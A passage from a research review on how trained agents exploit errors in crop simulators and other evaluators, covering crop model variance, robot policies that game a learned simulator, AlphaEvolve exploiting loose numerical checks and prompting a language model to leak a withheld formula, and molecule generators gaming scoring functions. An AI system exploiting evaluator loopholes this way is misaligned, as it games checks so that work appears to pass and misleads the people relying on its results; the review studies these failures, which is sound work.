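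On average, parameters accounted for 69 percent of the variance and structure for 31 percent. The parameter share was more than 85 percent in the French data but only 46 percent in the Australian data. For emergence, which had no calibration data, the parameter share averaged 41 percent.

Earlier studies had generally found that structure matters more than parameters. In most of them, a single team varied the parameters within assumed ranges or according to the measurement error, which leaves out the different choices that separate teams make. The original Australian study compared separate groups and reported a standard deviation of 4.3 days within structures and 11.9 days between them. When these figures are squared, parameters account for only about 12 percent of the variance. But most structures had only one group using them, so a difference between two structures also included the difference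 between two groups' parameter choices. The 2025 analysis corrects for this.

The researchers checked their result with a second method. Nineteen groups had repeated their work using a standard calibration protocol that the researchers developed. Each group therefore had two predictions for every date, one from its usual calibration and one from the protocol, and the difference between them gave another estimate of parameter variance. A difference of 10 days counts as a variance of 50 days². The share from parameters again came to 69 percent. The main value of the second estimate is that it covers many more structures than the first, but it isn't fully independent because it uses the structure variance from the first method.

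The protocol replaces each group's judgment about which parameters to adjust with a statistical rule. For every observed stage, the modeler first adjusts one parameter that shifts the date by a similar amount in all fields, usually the required number of degree-days. The modeler then tries other parameters one at a time, keeping each only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty for added complexity. The penalty discourages overfitting, in which a model fits noise in the calibration data and predicts new fields worse. When all the groups used the protocol, variability among their simulations fell by 22 percent and their prediction error fell by 11 percent. An 11 percent reduction in the median Australian error of 9 days is about one day.

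The 69 percent figure has a narrow basis. Only three model structures were used by more than one group, and none by more than four. The groups were volunteers and may not represent the full range of plausible models. The analysis also covers only phenology. Yield is harder to calibrate, which could increase the share from parameters. But simulating yield also takes more equations, and that could increase the share from structure. Wallach and colleagues leave open which effect would be larger.

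The variance also measures only disagreement among the 23 structures. If they all ignored a disease that delays flowering, they would all be wrong on infected fields, but this shared error would not increase the variance.

*Climate change impact on wheat and maize growth in Ethiopia* (Rettie, Gayler and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of model structure on projected yield. It combined four versions of crop growth, two of soil organic matter, two of soil water and three of soil heat into 48 models. A single team ran all of them, so differences between teams did not affect the results. Most of the uncertainty in the projected change in yield came from the choice of crop growth equations. The soil water equations contributed a considerable part, which comparisons of complete models cannot isolate. The soil equations matter for an agent because irrigation and fertilizer act on the crop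 through the soil.

### Errors in the processes that an agent controls

An agent can exploit an error only if its actions lead to the conditions where the error occurs. An agent that controls fertilizer and irrigation influences leaf growth, water use, nitrogen supply and losses, and soil oxygen. If it also chooses the planting date, it influences the crop's exposure to frost and heat.

**Leaf area and light.** The models disagree widely about a crop's leaf area index, which is the area of leaf above each square meter of ground. Stöckle and Kemanian report a comparison of 16 wheat models in which the 20th and 80th percentiles of the simulated maximum index at the Australian site were 2 and 5. A common formula gives the share of light that a canopy captures as 1 − e^(−k × leaf area index), where k is often about 0.5. With that k, a canopy with an index of 2 captures 63 percent of the light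 and one with an index of 5 captures 92 percent, but going from 5 to 8 adds only 6 points. Errors in leaf area therefore matter most for thin canopies. If a simulator makes young leaves respond too strongly to nitrogen, an agent would gain simulated yield by fertilizing early, when real plants could use less of the nitrogen.

Estimates of how efficiently a crop turns light into growth also vary. Stöckle and Kemanian cite a review that put the maximum for maize at 4 grams per megajoule of usable light, and other research that reported 4.8 and 5.1, or 20 to 28 percent more. An error in this efficiency changes all yields by a similar proportion, so an agent can exploit it less than its size suggests.

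**Water use.** Evapotranspiration, the water a field loses through evaporation and through the crop's leaves, determines how soon the crop needs irrigation. The 23 maize models used three families of equations to calculate it. *Simulation of Maize Evapotranspiration* (Kimball et al., 2019) notes that predictions in an earlier comparison varied widely and that there were no field measurements to show which models were right. AgMIP then organized comparisons with measured water use, the second of which included 41 maize models.

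As Kimball and colleagues explain, a model that overstates evapotranspiration may run out of soil water before the next rain and then understate growth and yield. An agent trained in such a model would overvalue irrigation and probably spend money on water the crop doesn't need, though the harvest might not suffer. The opposite error is likely to do more harm. If the simulated soil stays moist for too long, skipping irrigation saves money in the simulator while the real crop dries out.

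The models also differ in how easily roots extract water from drying soil. According to Rettie and colleagues, three of their four crop growth models include the effect of soil holding water more tightly as it dries. The fourth, GECROS, leaves this effect out until the soil reaches the wilting point. If the first three are more accurate, an agent trained with GECROS could learn to delay irrigation longer than a real crop would tolerate.

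**Nitrogen supply.** Some models cannot represent a nitrogen shortage. Only 20 of the 27 wheat models that Asseng and colleagues compared simulated nitrogen, and three of the 23 maize models (Hybrid-Maize, LPJmL and SARRA-H) simulated no stress other than water shortage. In such a model, an agent that pays for fertilizer would learn to apply none, because this would not reduce the simulated yield. A developer would notice this quickly, so it is unlikely to mislead anyone.

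A wrong estimate of the nitrogen that the soil supplies would be harder to notice. It would barely show in records from well-fertilized fields, because the crop there has enough nitrogen either way. At the Brazilian maize site, farmworkers applied no nitrogen fertilizer because decomposing organic matter released enough. A model that understated this release would make fertilizer look necessary there. If a model overstated the release on a poorer soil, fertilizer would look wasteful, and an agent would profit in simulation by applying too little. Models also calculate the release differently. Of the two organic matter models in the Ethiopian study, one divides the material into three pools that decay at different rates, and the other divides it into six.

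Errors in simulated evapotranspiration cause errors in simulated leaching. In a hypothetical season, a field receives 600 mm of rain and irrigation, loses 50 mm to runoff and ends with as much water in the soil as it started with. If the real evapotranspiration is 450 mm, then 100 mm drains below the roots. If the simulator calculates 500 mm of evapotranspiration, an error of 11 percent, then its drainage is 50 mm, half the real amount. If the draining water contains 20 mg of nitrogen per liter, the simulated field leaches 10 kg of nitrogen per hectare and the real field leaches 20 kg.

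A penalty for leaching would then cover only half of the pollution an agent causes, and the agent would use more nitrogen and water than it should. DSSAT's discarded evaporation routine erred in this direction. Six of the 23 maize models had no soil carbon or nitrogen model, so they could not calculate leaching from soil nitrate. A penalty for leaching would have no effect on an agent trained in one of these unless the developer added the missing equations.

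Nitrous oxide is probably harder to simulate than leaching, because the microbes that produce it respond to soil water, temperature, oxygen and nitrogen together. A large share of the season's emissions can come in a few days, often after rain on fertilized soil. If the simulated soil dries too quickly, the model will understate these peaks, and an agent penalized for emissions could keep fertilizing before storms with little penalty. If the simulated soil stays wet too long, the agent would be more cautious than necessary.

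**Excess water.** Of the 23 maize models in Bassu and colleagues' table of model features, 15 ignored the lack of oxygen in waterlogged soil. Seven included oxygen stress, and an eighth, EPIC, accounted for soil aeration. The 15 have the same gap as the simulator in the invented irrigation example, so an agent with cheap water could saturate the soil without any simulated harm to the roots. APSIM, WOFOST and DSSAT's version of CERES-Maize are among the seven, so an agent trained in one of them should encounter some penalty for saturating the soil, though the table doesn't show whether the penalty is large enough to deter the agent.

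Asseng and colleagues found that even wheat models that include heat stress may simulate it incorrectly, because the effect of heat on leaves or growth also depends on a model's other equations. The models disagreed more when the researchers raised temperatures, particularly beyond 3 °C of warming. No one had tested any of the 27 models against crops grown with both high temperatures and extra carbon dioxide.

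Damage at flowering matters most for planting decisions, because a few hot days can prevent pollination and leave a healthy-looking plant with little grain. Stöckle and Kemanian name pollination failure among the main difficulties in simulating yield, since it happens abruptly once conditions pass a threshold. The maize comparison lists no heat stress for DSSAT's CERES-Maize, and for WOFOST it lists an effect on vegetative growth but none on the reproductive organs. If WOFOSTGym has the same omission, an agent that chooses the planting date could get a long growing season by putting flowering in the hottest weeks, and its simulated crop would still set a full load of grain. The standard gym-DSSAT agent could not make this mistake, because it does not choose the planting date.

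## Experiments in which agents exploited a simulator

To show that an agent has exploited one of the errors described so far, and not just that the error exists, researchers must check the agent's results against something more reliable than the simulator it trained in. For a crop, that check is usually a field trial, which takes a whole season. Researchers in robotics, mathematics and chemistry have had faster checks, though some were much more reliable than others.

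### A robot that fell outside its simulator

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. In 2025, researchers published the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands. When the network runs repeatedly on its own predictions, it serves as a learned simulator where a policy can practice walking. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the network and tested whether policies trained in it could walk.

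Singh had no robot, so the standard of truth was another simulator, built in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates motion from masses, forces and contacts. The walking policy that the original researchers had released fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this simulator. However, when Singh replayed recorded joint commands in it, its predictions became worse within two seconds than assuming that the robot's state had not changed.

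The rebuilt simulators learned from the only recording that the original researchers had released, 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground. Singh held out parts of the recording for testing. Over two seconds, simulators trained by the published method were off by 3.4 degrees in the joint angles, but their predictions of the robot's position were off by 0.51 m over a distance of 1.5 m. Assuming that the robot keeps its last velocity gave a smaller position error of 0.45 m.

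Singh then trained policies in three rebuilt simulators and tested them in the physics model, where they fell in all 80 episodes. A policy trained the same way in the simulator that the original researchers had released fell in 10 percent of episodes. Two later policies from that simulator fell in about a third of episodes but still walked. The physics model was therefore not too difficult for policies trained only in a neural network.

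The policies that always fell had earned more reward in training than the one that walked, with returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 compared with 2.07. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because training in the released simulator, unlike in the rebuilt ones, subtracted a penalty for uncertain predictions. Stronger evidence of exploitation is that the same policies hardly ever fell in simulation. Singh attributes this to the recording, which contained no falls.

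A separate part of the network predicts when an episode ends in a fall. In all 10,000 recorded rows the correct prediction was no fall, so this part could avoid every training error by never predicting one.

As a result, at most one of 512 simulated episodes (0.2 percent) ended in a fall. The agent lost no reward for an unstable gait and kept earning it for following the commanded speed. A gradual buildup of small errors cannot fully explain why the simulated robots so rarely fell. Even when Singh gave the simulators the robot's true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases.

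The policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original researchers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator. The search for reward may not explain all of this distance, because only 12.8 percent of the velocities that the robots had to follow in training were close to any in the recording.

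### More accurate simulators, worse policies

Training on more data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps of motion in the physics model, including stumbling and random movement, and trained new simulators on them. The table compares two of the new simulators with the released one. The errors cover all 45 numbers that describe the robot's state, each divided by its usual variation. The last column shows the result of running the original researchers' policy, which walks well in the physics model, inside each simulator.

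| Simulator | Error after 1 step | After 8 steps | After 100 steps (2 seconds) | Simulated episodes in which the policy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0% |
| 6 million steps | 0.101 | 0.152 | 0.393 | 23% |
| 6 million steps, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 39% |

The simulator with the longest training was the most accurate for up to two seconds, but it was also the one in which a good policy fell most often. A policy that Singh trained in the other new simulator failed differently, by ending each simulated episode after a single step. The penalty for uncertainty in its reward outweighed anything it could gain by walking, so stopping at once gave the highest total. Singh attributes part of the failure to mistakes in training the new simulators, including covering only about a tenth of the data, or a fifth in the simulator trained twice as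 long.

Singh also made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 became more accurate one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced policies that could walk, including the three with the smallest eight-step error. Singh does not know why. Running the trusted policy inside each simulator ranked them much better than prediction error did, and the results had a correlation of about 0.8 with how well the trained policies walked. But this test may only measure how far each copy had moved from the original.

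Even a good reference model can mislead researchers if they use it to measure the wrong thing. Singh first ranked nine versions of the released simulator by the reward their policies earned in the physics model. Two badly damaged versions ranked third and fourth because their policies just stood still, and a robot that stands still never falls. Singh then switched to a score that gives almost no credit for standing.

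### Loose checks in mathematics

In mathematics, a proof can serve as the standard of truth. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs, scores each version with a user-supplied evaluator, and continues from the best ones. The evaluator takes the place of the simulator, so the search can exploit any error in the evaluator.

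One problem asks for a function f that maximizes

(smallest overlap between f and a copy of itself, over shifts from 0 to 1) / (area under f)².

Mathematicians had already found a function that scores about 0.37 and proved that no function can score above 0.411. The evaluator calculated the overlap and the area by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited this method and received impossibly high scores.

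For example, suppose a function equals 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, except in some extremely narrow gaps where it is 0. If half of the sampled points fall in gaps, the program calculates an area of 0.5 instead of almost 1. The square of the area is then about a quarter of its true value, so if the program gets the overlap right, the score is about four times too high.

The researchers had more success on related problems when they allowed only step functions, for which a program can calculate the integrals exactly. On one of these problems, AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from about 0.902 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. That function is also highly irregular, but its score is genuine, so a strange-looking solution is a reason to check the evaluator but doesn't prove that something is wrong.

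Tao, one of the researchers, gives another example in the blog post *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted polygons in which every corner is equally far from four other corners, but its program accepted distances that were only nearly equal. Tao writes that AlphaEvolve was very good at finding such loopholes. It also found many sound results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36.

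One remedy is to search with a fast check and confirm the result with a strict one. For example, AlphaEvolve designed a path for moving a solid object around two corners of a three-dimensional corridor. The researchers estimated the volume of the largest object that could follow it at 1.84, compared with 1.77 for the best earlier design. A slower, rigorous calculation proved that the volume was at least 1.81, which is still an improvement. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a bound on the speed of matrix multiplication, in which the search used rounded arithmetic and the researchers then recalculated the result with exact fractions.

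AlphaEvolve also exploited a gap in the rules when it wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could question a language model that knew the function. The researchers had told this model not to reveal it, but certain questions led the model to repeat the formula. The best programs came to depend on those questions. Their guesses were correct, so the problem did not show up in their scores. The trick stopped working when the researchers limited the model's answers to yes and no.

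### Molecules with high predicted scores

Drug designers use similar searches to generate molecules. A program proposes molecules, a scoring function estimates how useful each would be, and the search moves toward those with high scores. A laboratory test would be the best check on these scores, but many studies of exploitation in this field rely on weaker evidence.

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) split data on which molecules are active against a protein into two halves and trained a classifier on each. Generators then searched for molecules that the first classifier scored highly. If those molecules were really active, the second classifier should have scored them highly too, but its scores stayed well below those of the first and sometimes fell as the search went on. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting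 quirks of the first classifier.

But the second classifier was no more reliable than the first, and Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) dispute the conclusion in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They set aside a tenth of the molecules before training any classifier. Among these and close variants of them, the two classifiers' scores already differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the molecules that the first classifier scored highest. For one protein, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first classifier scored below 0.2 on the second. A generator that only picked high-scoring molecules similar to these would have produced the same gap.

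This is the bias from selecting the highest of many noisy scores, and it was large because the data were poor. Each of the three datasets held fewer than 850 molecules, and one included only 40 active ones. The failure did not appear when Langevin and colleagues built tasks on which the classifiers agreed better from the start. They do not rule out exploitation, since generators still tend to propose molecules that are unstable or that chemists could not make.

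Scores based on formulas or physical calculations have also led to useless molecules. One common test score rewards molecules that dissolve more readily in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) notes that a very long carbon chain scores extremely well, and many generators repeated the same pattern of atoms. Such chains are greasy, so the prediction may be right. The fault is in the objective, which leaves out nearly everything else a drug needs.

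Docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule binds to a protein, may have both faults. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) describes a generator that maximized only the docking score for a protein called ClpP. It produced greasy molecules, which docking programs tend to score well but which dissolve poorly and stick to many proteins. This was a single run, and the researchers judged the molecules from general chemical knowledge instead of testing them.

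### Signs of exploitation

The clearest sign that an agent has exploited a simulator is a score that has been proven impossible, but few fields have such proofs. Crop researchers could look for physical impossibilities, such as a harvest that contains more nitrogen than the soil and fertilizer supplied. This would catch programming mistakes but probably few of the errors that matter most. For example, the high yields from soybeans planted in early April in CyclesGym would be possible in a year without a freeze.

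Too few failures can be a more useful warning. The simulated robots hardly ever fell, and no freeze destroyed the early soybeans in Turchetta and colleagues' simulations. If an agent takes obvious risks and never suffers a loss, either it has found a remarkable policy or its simulator cannot represent the loss. Researchers can tell which by simulating a known disaster, such as a recorded freeze that killed a crop, and checking whether the simulated crop dies.

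Distance from the data is weaker evidence of exploitation, because a policy must usually depart from past practice to improve on it. Singh's distance of 6.6 to 7.9 would mean little without the comparison to a policy that walks and one that walks less reliably.

Another sign of exploitation is simulated reward that keeps rising while results under a better standard stall or fall. Langevin and colleagues showed that researchers need to know how much the two measures differ for ordinary candidates before they attribute the difference to the search. The same precaution applies when they test an agent's plan in a second crop model, so they need to run an ordinary plan in it too. In DSSAT, Tao and colleagues' policy for Florida maize earned about $1,425 per hectare, and the growers' guide earned $984. Suppose a second model put the agent's plan at $1,100. The agent's advantage would be almost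 unchanged if that model also lowered the guide's plan to $660, but most of it would disappear if the guide's plan stayed at $984.

A researcher can test whether the behavior depends on the suspected error by correcting the error and retraining the agent. In Cycles, the researcher could make soybeans more sensitive to cold and see whether the retrained agent plants later. A later planting date would show that the agent's choice depends on the cold tolerance parameter, but only observations of real soybeans could show which value is right.

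Exploitation differs from overfitting, although the two can occur together. An overfitted simulator has fitted the noise in its data, so it predicts new data from the same source poorly. A test on held-out records can reveal this. Renz and colleagues' classifiers had a problem of this kind. Exploitation depends on what the policy does, and a simulator can pass the same test and still be exploited. Singh's held-out recordings contained the same steady trot as the training data, so they could not show how the simulators would treat a stumble.

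### What applies to crop models

Some kinds of exploitation should be harder in a crop model than in Singh's neural networks. A crop model's equations keep track of water and nitrogen even under unusual management, whereas a neural network has no such constraint unless someone builds it in. Crop agents also have fewer ways to reach strange situations. The Florida maize agent made only about 160 choices in a whole season, while the robot's policy chooses 1,200 numbers in two seconds, one for each of 12 joints at 100 steps.

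Researchers mostly calibrate crop models on competently managed trials, which contain few drowned, frozen or starved crops. A neural network trained on these trials would not learn to predict such failures. A crop model may have equations for them, but the data would provide little information about their parameters.

Crop models could also have numerical loopholes. In a model that treats soil layers as leaking buckets, a layer drains only when its water content exceeds a fixed limit. An agent that observes soil water exactly could irrigate to just below that limit every day, and the simulator would calculate no drainage and therefore no leaching. Soil in a real field varies from place to place, so some spots would drain anyway.

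Docking scores may be the closest parallel. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, says a score's weaknesses are relatively contained when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, but warns that the risk grows when a generator optimizes the same score. Agronomists have mostly used crop models to compare plans written by people, which already avoid many practices that farmers know to be harmful. A trained agent can learn to avoid those practices only from the simulator or the reward.

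One practical advantage of crop models is that people can read their equations. Singh had to infer from the neural networks' behavior that they could not predict falls. Before training begins, a crop modeler can check whether a model includes waterlogging or frost damage and, if either is missing, restrict the agent's actions or add the process. Reading the equations helps less when the model includes the process but has a wrong parameter.

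## Agents trained in crop simulators and tested under changed conditions

Most studies of crop agents evaluate them in the same simulator used to train them. A few also test agents with different weather, sites or soils, and one tested its agents in a different crop model. These tests can reveal that a policy works only under narrow conditions, but they do not show whether it benefits from an error in the crop model it was trained on.

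### Gains in the training simulator

In *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022) trained agents in gym-DSSAT to fertilize maize, using the 1999 season in Ames, Iowa, and the 1982 season in Gainesville, Florida. They compared the agents with plans that applied a single dose of nitrogen when the plants had five expanded leaves. In Iowa, the best single dose was 280 kg per hectare, which produced 21,710 kg of simulated plant matter above ground, including stalks and leaves. The trained policy produced 21,712 kg with 240 kg of nitrogen, but earned only 0.2 percent more reward than the single dose.

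The Florida policy gained much more. It produced 6,311 kg of plant matter with 80 kg of nitrogen, while the best single dose, 160 kg, produced 5,190 kg. Leaching fell from 97 kg to 33 kg. However, the simulated field had no irrigation, which Wu and colleagues call unrealistic for Florida.

The weather in training may also have made the task too easy. This study and two related ones used non-random weather, according to *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management* (Balderas, Chen and colleagues, 2024). An agent that faces the same storms in every simulated season can learn their dates and fertilize after them, but a farmer doesn't know the dates in advance. Balderas and colleagues instead trained agents on random weather and compared two common learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a policy in small steps, did better when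 the agent controlled only fertilizer or only irrigation. A deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, did better when the agent controlled both.

In WOFOSTGym, the agents that Solow and colleagues trained on wheat clearly outperformed a fixed schedule of nitrogen and water. On jujube, a fruit tree simulated for three seasons, the agents could not match a fixed schedule.

### New weather, sites and soils

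The developers of CropGym trained an agent to fertilize winter wheat on Dutch weather from the odd years between 1990 and 2022. They tested it on the even years, first in the Netherlands and then at a warmer, drier site in France. For comparison, they calculated the best amount of nitrogen for each test season with full knowledge of its weather.

When there was enough rain, the agent came close to this upper limit in both climates. In dry years it applied too much nitrogen. In two of the Dutch test years the best amount was zero, and the agent lost reward by fertilizing anyway. At the French site, where lack of rain limited the yield in six of the test years, the agent was still competitive with a fixed plan based on standard practice.

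In the CyclesGym experiments, moving to a second location removed most of the agent's advantage over fixed fertilizer plans. In one-year maize trials with new weather, the agent earned about $2,070 per hectare at the training location, $130 more than the better of two fixed plans. At the second location it earned $1,770, only $30 more than the better plan. Another agent, trained on a single year's weather, earned $1,650 there, less than either plan. The CyclesGym paper warns that its results apply only within the simulator and should not support strong claims about farming.

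*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) reports a much larger drop. The researchers used PPO to train a wheat policy in WOFOSTGym with one year's weather, one site near South Dakota and one soil. The policy produced 5,976 kg per hectare under those conditions, but 110 kg when they changed the year, site and soil together. A good harvest was possible in the new conditions, since a team of language-model agents with no training on the task produced 6,519 kg.

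The trained policy did much worse in the new conditions, but not because it withheld inputs. It applied 632 kg of nitrogen per hectare and 1.13 m of irrigation, compared with 554 kg and 1.41 m in the old conditions. The crop model's equations stayed the same, so an error in them cannot explain the drop in performance. If a policy like this failed on a real farm, researchers could easily blame the simulator when the cause was too little variety in training.

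### How WOFOSTGym calibrates its simulator

Calibration compares the crop model's results with field records, whereas changing the weather or the soil does not test the model's equations. Solow and colleagues calibrated the model for the grape cultivars mentioned earlier by adjusting the seven parameters that determine the dates of bud break, bloom and the onset of ripening.

Their program works through the stages in order. For each one, it adjusts the parameters that affect that stage and tries to minimize

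√(mean squared error for this stage + mean squared error for the stage before).

If the typical error is 3 days for bloom and 4 days for bud break, the result is 5 days. Including bud break discourages the program from improving its bloom predictions at the expense of its bud break predictions.

The program searches by Bayesian optimization. It runs the crop model with some trial values and fits a statistical model to the resulting errors, which it uses to estimate the likely error for untried values and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tries the values with the largest expected improvement, and repeats this for 500 steps. This usually takes far fewer trials than testing every combination.

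The program keeps the parameters with the lowest error on only a few years of records, so some of the apparent accuracy may be luck. It also calibrates only the timing of growth stages, so it doesn't correct errors in how the simulated vines respond to nitrogen or water, which the agent controls. Solow and colleagues advise caution about transferring policies from WOFOSTGym to real farms.

*NDRL* (2025) calibrated DSSAT's simulated yields to cotton experiments on a farm in Xinjiang, China, before training agents to irrigate and fertilize. The simulated yields were typically off by 5.0 percent in 2023 and 2.7 percent in 2024. The error could be larger under an irrigation and fertilizer schedule that an agent invents.

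### One policy design in three simulators

In AgriManager, Gui and colleagues trained the same kind of policy in DSSAT, WOFOST and Cycles. An ordinary neural network would have to be changed for each simulator, because it takes a fixed list of numbers as input and chooses from a fixed list of actions. AgriManager instead uses Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, which receives its instructions and the state of the field as text.

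In the single-season tasks, the language model makes a decision every ten simulated days. Each prompt contains the objective, the latest readings and the permitted actions. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then an action, which a program passes to the simulator. If the program cannot interpret the answer, it applies no fertilizer or water.

During training, the model manages each season four times under the same conditions. The algorithm then makes the choices from the more profitable attempts more likely. Profit is measured in grain. For maize it equals

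yield − 3.5 × nitrogen − 0.05 × irrigation,

with yield and nitrogen in kilograms per hectare and irrigation in millimeters.

Gui and colleagues also trained versions that answered without reasoning first. In WOFOST, many of these learned to do nothing, because a poorly chosen dose of fertilizer costs more than it earns. Once a version did nothing in all four attempts at a season, every attempt earned the same reward, so the algorithm had no better attempt to learn from. The results below are for the versions that reason, averaged over three training runs.

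The policies performed fairly well in unusual weather. After training on ordinary weather, the language model's potato policy earned the equivalent of 8.55 tonnes per hectare in moderate seasons and 6.83 in drought, compared with about 0.1 for doing nothing. A PPO network trained on the same number of seasons earned 5.99 and 3.29. But when the researchers let PPO reuse each batch of data eight times, it earned 9.35 and 7.79, though they did only one such training run. The language model's lead over the first PPO network may therefore reflect how little that network learned from each season.

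Policies trained on other crops were also tested on barley, groundnut, pigeon pea and seed onion. Their profits averaged 1.63 to 1.83 tonnes, compared with 0.42 for doing nothing. However, they did worse than doing nothing in about a third of these seasons.

Another test changed only what the policy could observe. Without readings of soil moisture and nutrients, the maize policy in WOFOST kept 17 percent of its gain over doing nothing. Renaming the readings reduced the gain by only about a tenth. The benchmark also varies the objective, and one version rewards yield alone.

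### Moving policies between simulators

For the transfer test, Gui and colleagues trained a separate maize policy in each of the three simulators, then ran every policy in all three without further training. The table gives profits in tonnes of grain per hectare. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Policy | Tested in DSSAT | Tested in WOFOST | Tested in Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in DSSAT | 6.97 | 4.60 | 9.87 |
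| Trained in WOFOST | 3.91 | 6.41 | 10.11 |
| Trained in Cycles | 3.05 | 4.21 | 11.35 |
| Untrained language model | 1.07 | 5.03 | 10.71 |
| No fertilizer or irrigation | 1.07 | 0.12 | 4.27 |
| Scripted plan | 7.36 | 2.22 | 10.83 |

One measure of a transferred policy's success is its gain over doing nothing, divided by the gain of a policy trained in the target simulator. In DSSAT, the policy from WOFOST recovered 48 percent of that gain, or (3.91 − 1.07) / (6.97 − 1.07), and the policy from Cycles recovered 33 percent. Policies moved into WOFOST recovered 65 to 71 percent, and those moved into Cycles recovered 79 to 82 percent.

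Despite the higher percentages, training in another simulator made the model perform worse in WOFOST and Cycles. By the same measure, the untrained language model already achieved 78 percent of the gain in WOFOST and 91 percent in Cycles. All four policies moved into those two simulators did worse than the untrained model in every training run.

The two policies moved into DSSAT did better than the untrained model, but only because the untrained model never produced an answer that the program could interpret, and so applied nothing. Some transferred policies had the same problem. In one of the three runs that moved a policy from Cycles to DSSAT, the program could not interpret 91 percent of the answers. Part of the shortfall in DSSAT therefore comes from answers that did not follow the required format.

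Gui and colleagues also trained a single policy on a mixture of tasks from all three simulators, leaving out certain combinations of simulator, objective and permitted actions. The policy achieved 86 percent of the specialist's gain on one of the omitted combinations, maize profit in DSSAT. It had already trained in DSSAT with yield as the objective, so the simulator was not new to it. It scored slightly below the untrained model, on average, on the omitted profit tasks in WOFOST and Cycles.

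### Why the transfers do not isolate simulator error

Every transfer to a new simulator in AgriManager also changed the site, the weather, the readings and the permitted actions, so a policy could have lost profit because of those changes rather than because it had exploited errors in the old simulator.

| | DSSAT | WOFOST | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One site in Florida | 3,838 places, mostly in Europe | One site in Pennsylvania |
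| Nitrogen per decision | Any amount below 30 kg/ha | Four possible doses | Eleven levels, from 0 to 150 kg/ha |
| Irrigation per decision | Any amount below 40 mm | Four possible amounts, but not together with nitrogen | None |
| Decisions per season | 24 | 24 | 26 |

The change in readings alone could explain much of the loss. The policy observes soil nitrogen and moisture in WOFOST, but in DSSAT it receives measures of how much a shortage of either stresses the plants. The policy moved from WOFOST to DSSAT kept 48 percent of the possible gain, whereas hiding the soil readings within WOFOST left only 17 percent. The second test didn't replace the soil readings with measures of plant stress, so the two losses are not directly comparable, but it shows that a policy can lose most of its gain even when the crop model doesn't change.

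Gui and colleagues suggest that differences in how the simulators calculate crop growth may limit transfer, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from the effects of the other changes using their results.

Even with the same readings, actions and weather, a failed transfer between two crop models would show only that the models give different results for a policy, not which model is right. A successful transfer would also be hard to interpret, because a policy that overwatered in one model could score just as well in another that also omits waterlogging.

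### The missing experiment

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that shows a crop agent exploiting a specific, documented error in its crop model, though one may exist elsewhere, such as in an agronomy journal. Researchers have tested agents under other kinds of stress. *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability* (2024) examines a heat wave in 1983 and a drought in 1988, and *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026) adds noise to an agent's measurements. Neither test isolates an error in the crop model's equations. The early soybeans in CyclesGym may be a case of exploitation, but the error in how the model simulates frost damage is only suspected.

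A direct test needs two versions of one crop model that differ in a single process. WOFOST would suit this because its modular Python code makes processes fairly easy to change. The corrected version could be WOFOST with its equation for oxygen shortage in waterlogged soil, and the faulty version would be a copy without that equation. Fifteen of the 23 maize models that Bassu and colleagues compared have the same omission. Researchers would first need to confirm that WOFOSTGym uses the equation. Everything else, including the weather, soils, readings, actions and reward, would stay the same.

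The researchers would train an agent in the faulty version and save its policy at several points, such as after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seasons. They would then run each saved policy in both versions, using weather that the agent had not encountered in training. In each version, they would calculate

gain = profit from the agent's policy − profit from a fixed plan.

Subtracting the fixed plan's result matters because one version of the simulator may give higher yields under any management. If the agent were exploiting the error, its gain over the fixed plan would keep rising in the faulty version but stall or fall in the corrected one.

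The invented irrigation example from earlier can illustrate this. Suppose water is free, the fixed plan uses 200 mm, and the agent learns to irrigate more as training continues. The gains are in kilograms of grain per hectare.

| Agent's irrigation (mm) | Gain in faulty version | Gain in corrected version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 400 | 800 | 300 | 500 |
| 500 | 900 | −1,100 | 2,000 |

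At 300 mm the error has no effect. Going from 300 to 400 mm raises the gain by 300 kg in the faulty version but lowers it by 200 kg in the corrected one. Testing only at the end of training would reveal the loss at 500 mm, but not that an earlier policy had been better.

The penalty for using water would determine whether the agent reaches the error. In the invented example, the missing equation did not affect the choice when the penalty was at least 4 kg of grain per millimeter. AgriManager's penalty is only 0.05 kg, so its reward would give an agent little reason to avoid overwatering. Researchers could repeat the training with several penalties to find where the problem begins.

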